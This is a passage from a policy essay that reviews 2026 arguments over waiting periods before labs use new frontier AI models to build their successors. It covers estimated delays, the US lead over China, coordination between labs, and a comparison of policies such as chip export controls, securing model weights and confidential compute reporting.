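In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China down, such as tighter chip controls.

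Critics think the waiting periods are too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and estimated that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The earlier formula for a head start gives a similar result for the 60-day wait. If the new AI model makes research 1.5 times as fast, 60 days without it delays progress by 20 days, or by 120 days over six generations of models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop.

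In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) likes the idea of waiting periods but thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. He also prefers caps on the compute that labs use for research. These would limit experiments as well as large training runs, so they should work better than a cap on single runs if labs' leads come from secret methods.

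Even the measures that critics find too weak would use up a good part of the lead. If a 60-day wait applied only to American labs and delayed them by 126 days, it would use up about two-thirds of a six-month lead, assuming Chinese labs didn't slow down too. The 14-day wait would use up about a fifth. It is therefore hard to dispute Lifland's calculation that a slowdown of years needs China's agreement, even on generous assumptions about copying.

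Individual companies have even less room to slow down, because their closest rivals are other American labs. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that a pause by one lab would only change which company leads. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies describe the same pressure on companies and countries, and ask the American government to support international work on tools for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei wants frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, but notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

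In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and that the industry shouldn't police itself. A common speed limit could protect whichever lab is ahead when it begins. That doesn't make the limit a bad idea, but it is a reason to let a public agency set it.

### Policies that hold up under every answer

| Policy | If leads rest on secrets | If leads rest on scale | If methods need scale |
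|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Slow rivals' experiments | Strong | Strong, and reduce the value of stolen methods |
| Guarding methods | Essential | Little benefit | Matters mainly against rivals with many chips |
| Guarding weights | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| A cap on single training runs | Erodes quickly | Lasts | Erodes slowly |
| Limits on distillation | Useful | Useful | Useful |
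| A ban on downloading Chinese models | Little effect on Chinese progress | Little effect on Chinese progress | Little effect on Chinese progress |
| A slowdown by the leader alone | Risky, since secrets age | Safer if it continues to add chips | Safer if it continues to add chips |

Guarding weights is the safest choice, because a thief who takes them gets a finished model without needing the methods or the training compute. It is also technically easier than guarding ideas. Limits on distillation are useful for a similar reason, although they can only reduce copying. Chip controls work in almost every case, since even a rival that depends on clever methods needs compute to find and test them. They help least if the decisive methods take little compute to discover.

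Confidential reporting would help as well. Labs could tell a government agency how much compute they used for training and for research, and what multipliers they measured for their main methods at different scales. Embedded evaluators could check the figures against internal records. Reporting would burden the labs much less than a cap or a pause, and it would give the agency the numbers it needs to decide whether to spend additional money on tracking chips or on securing the labs.
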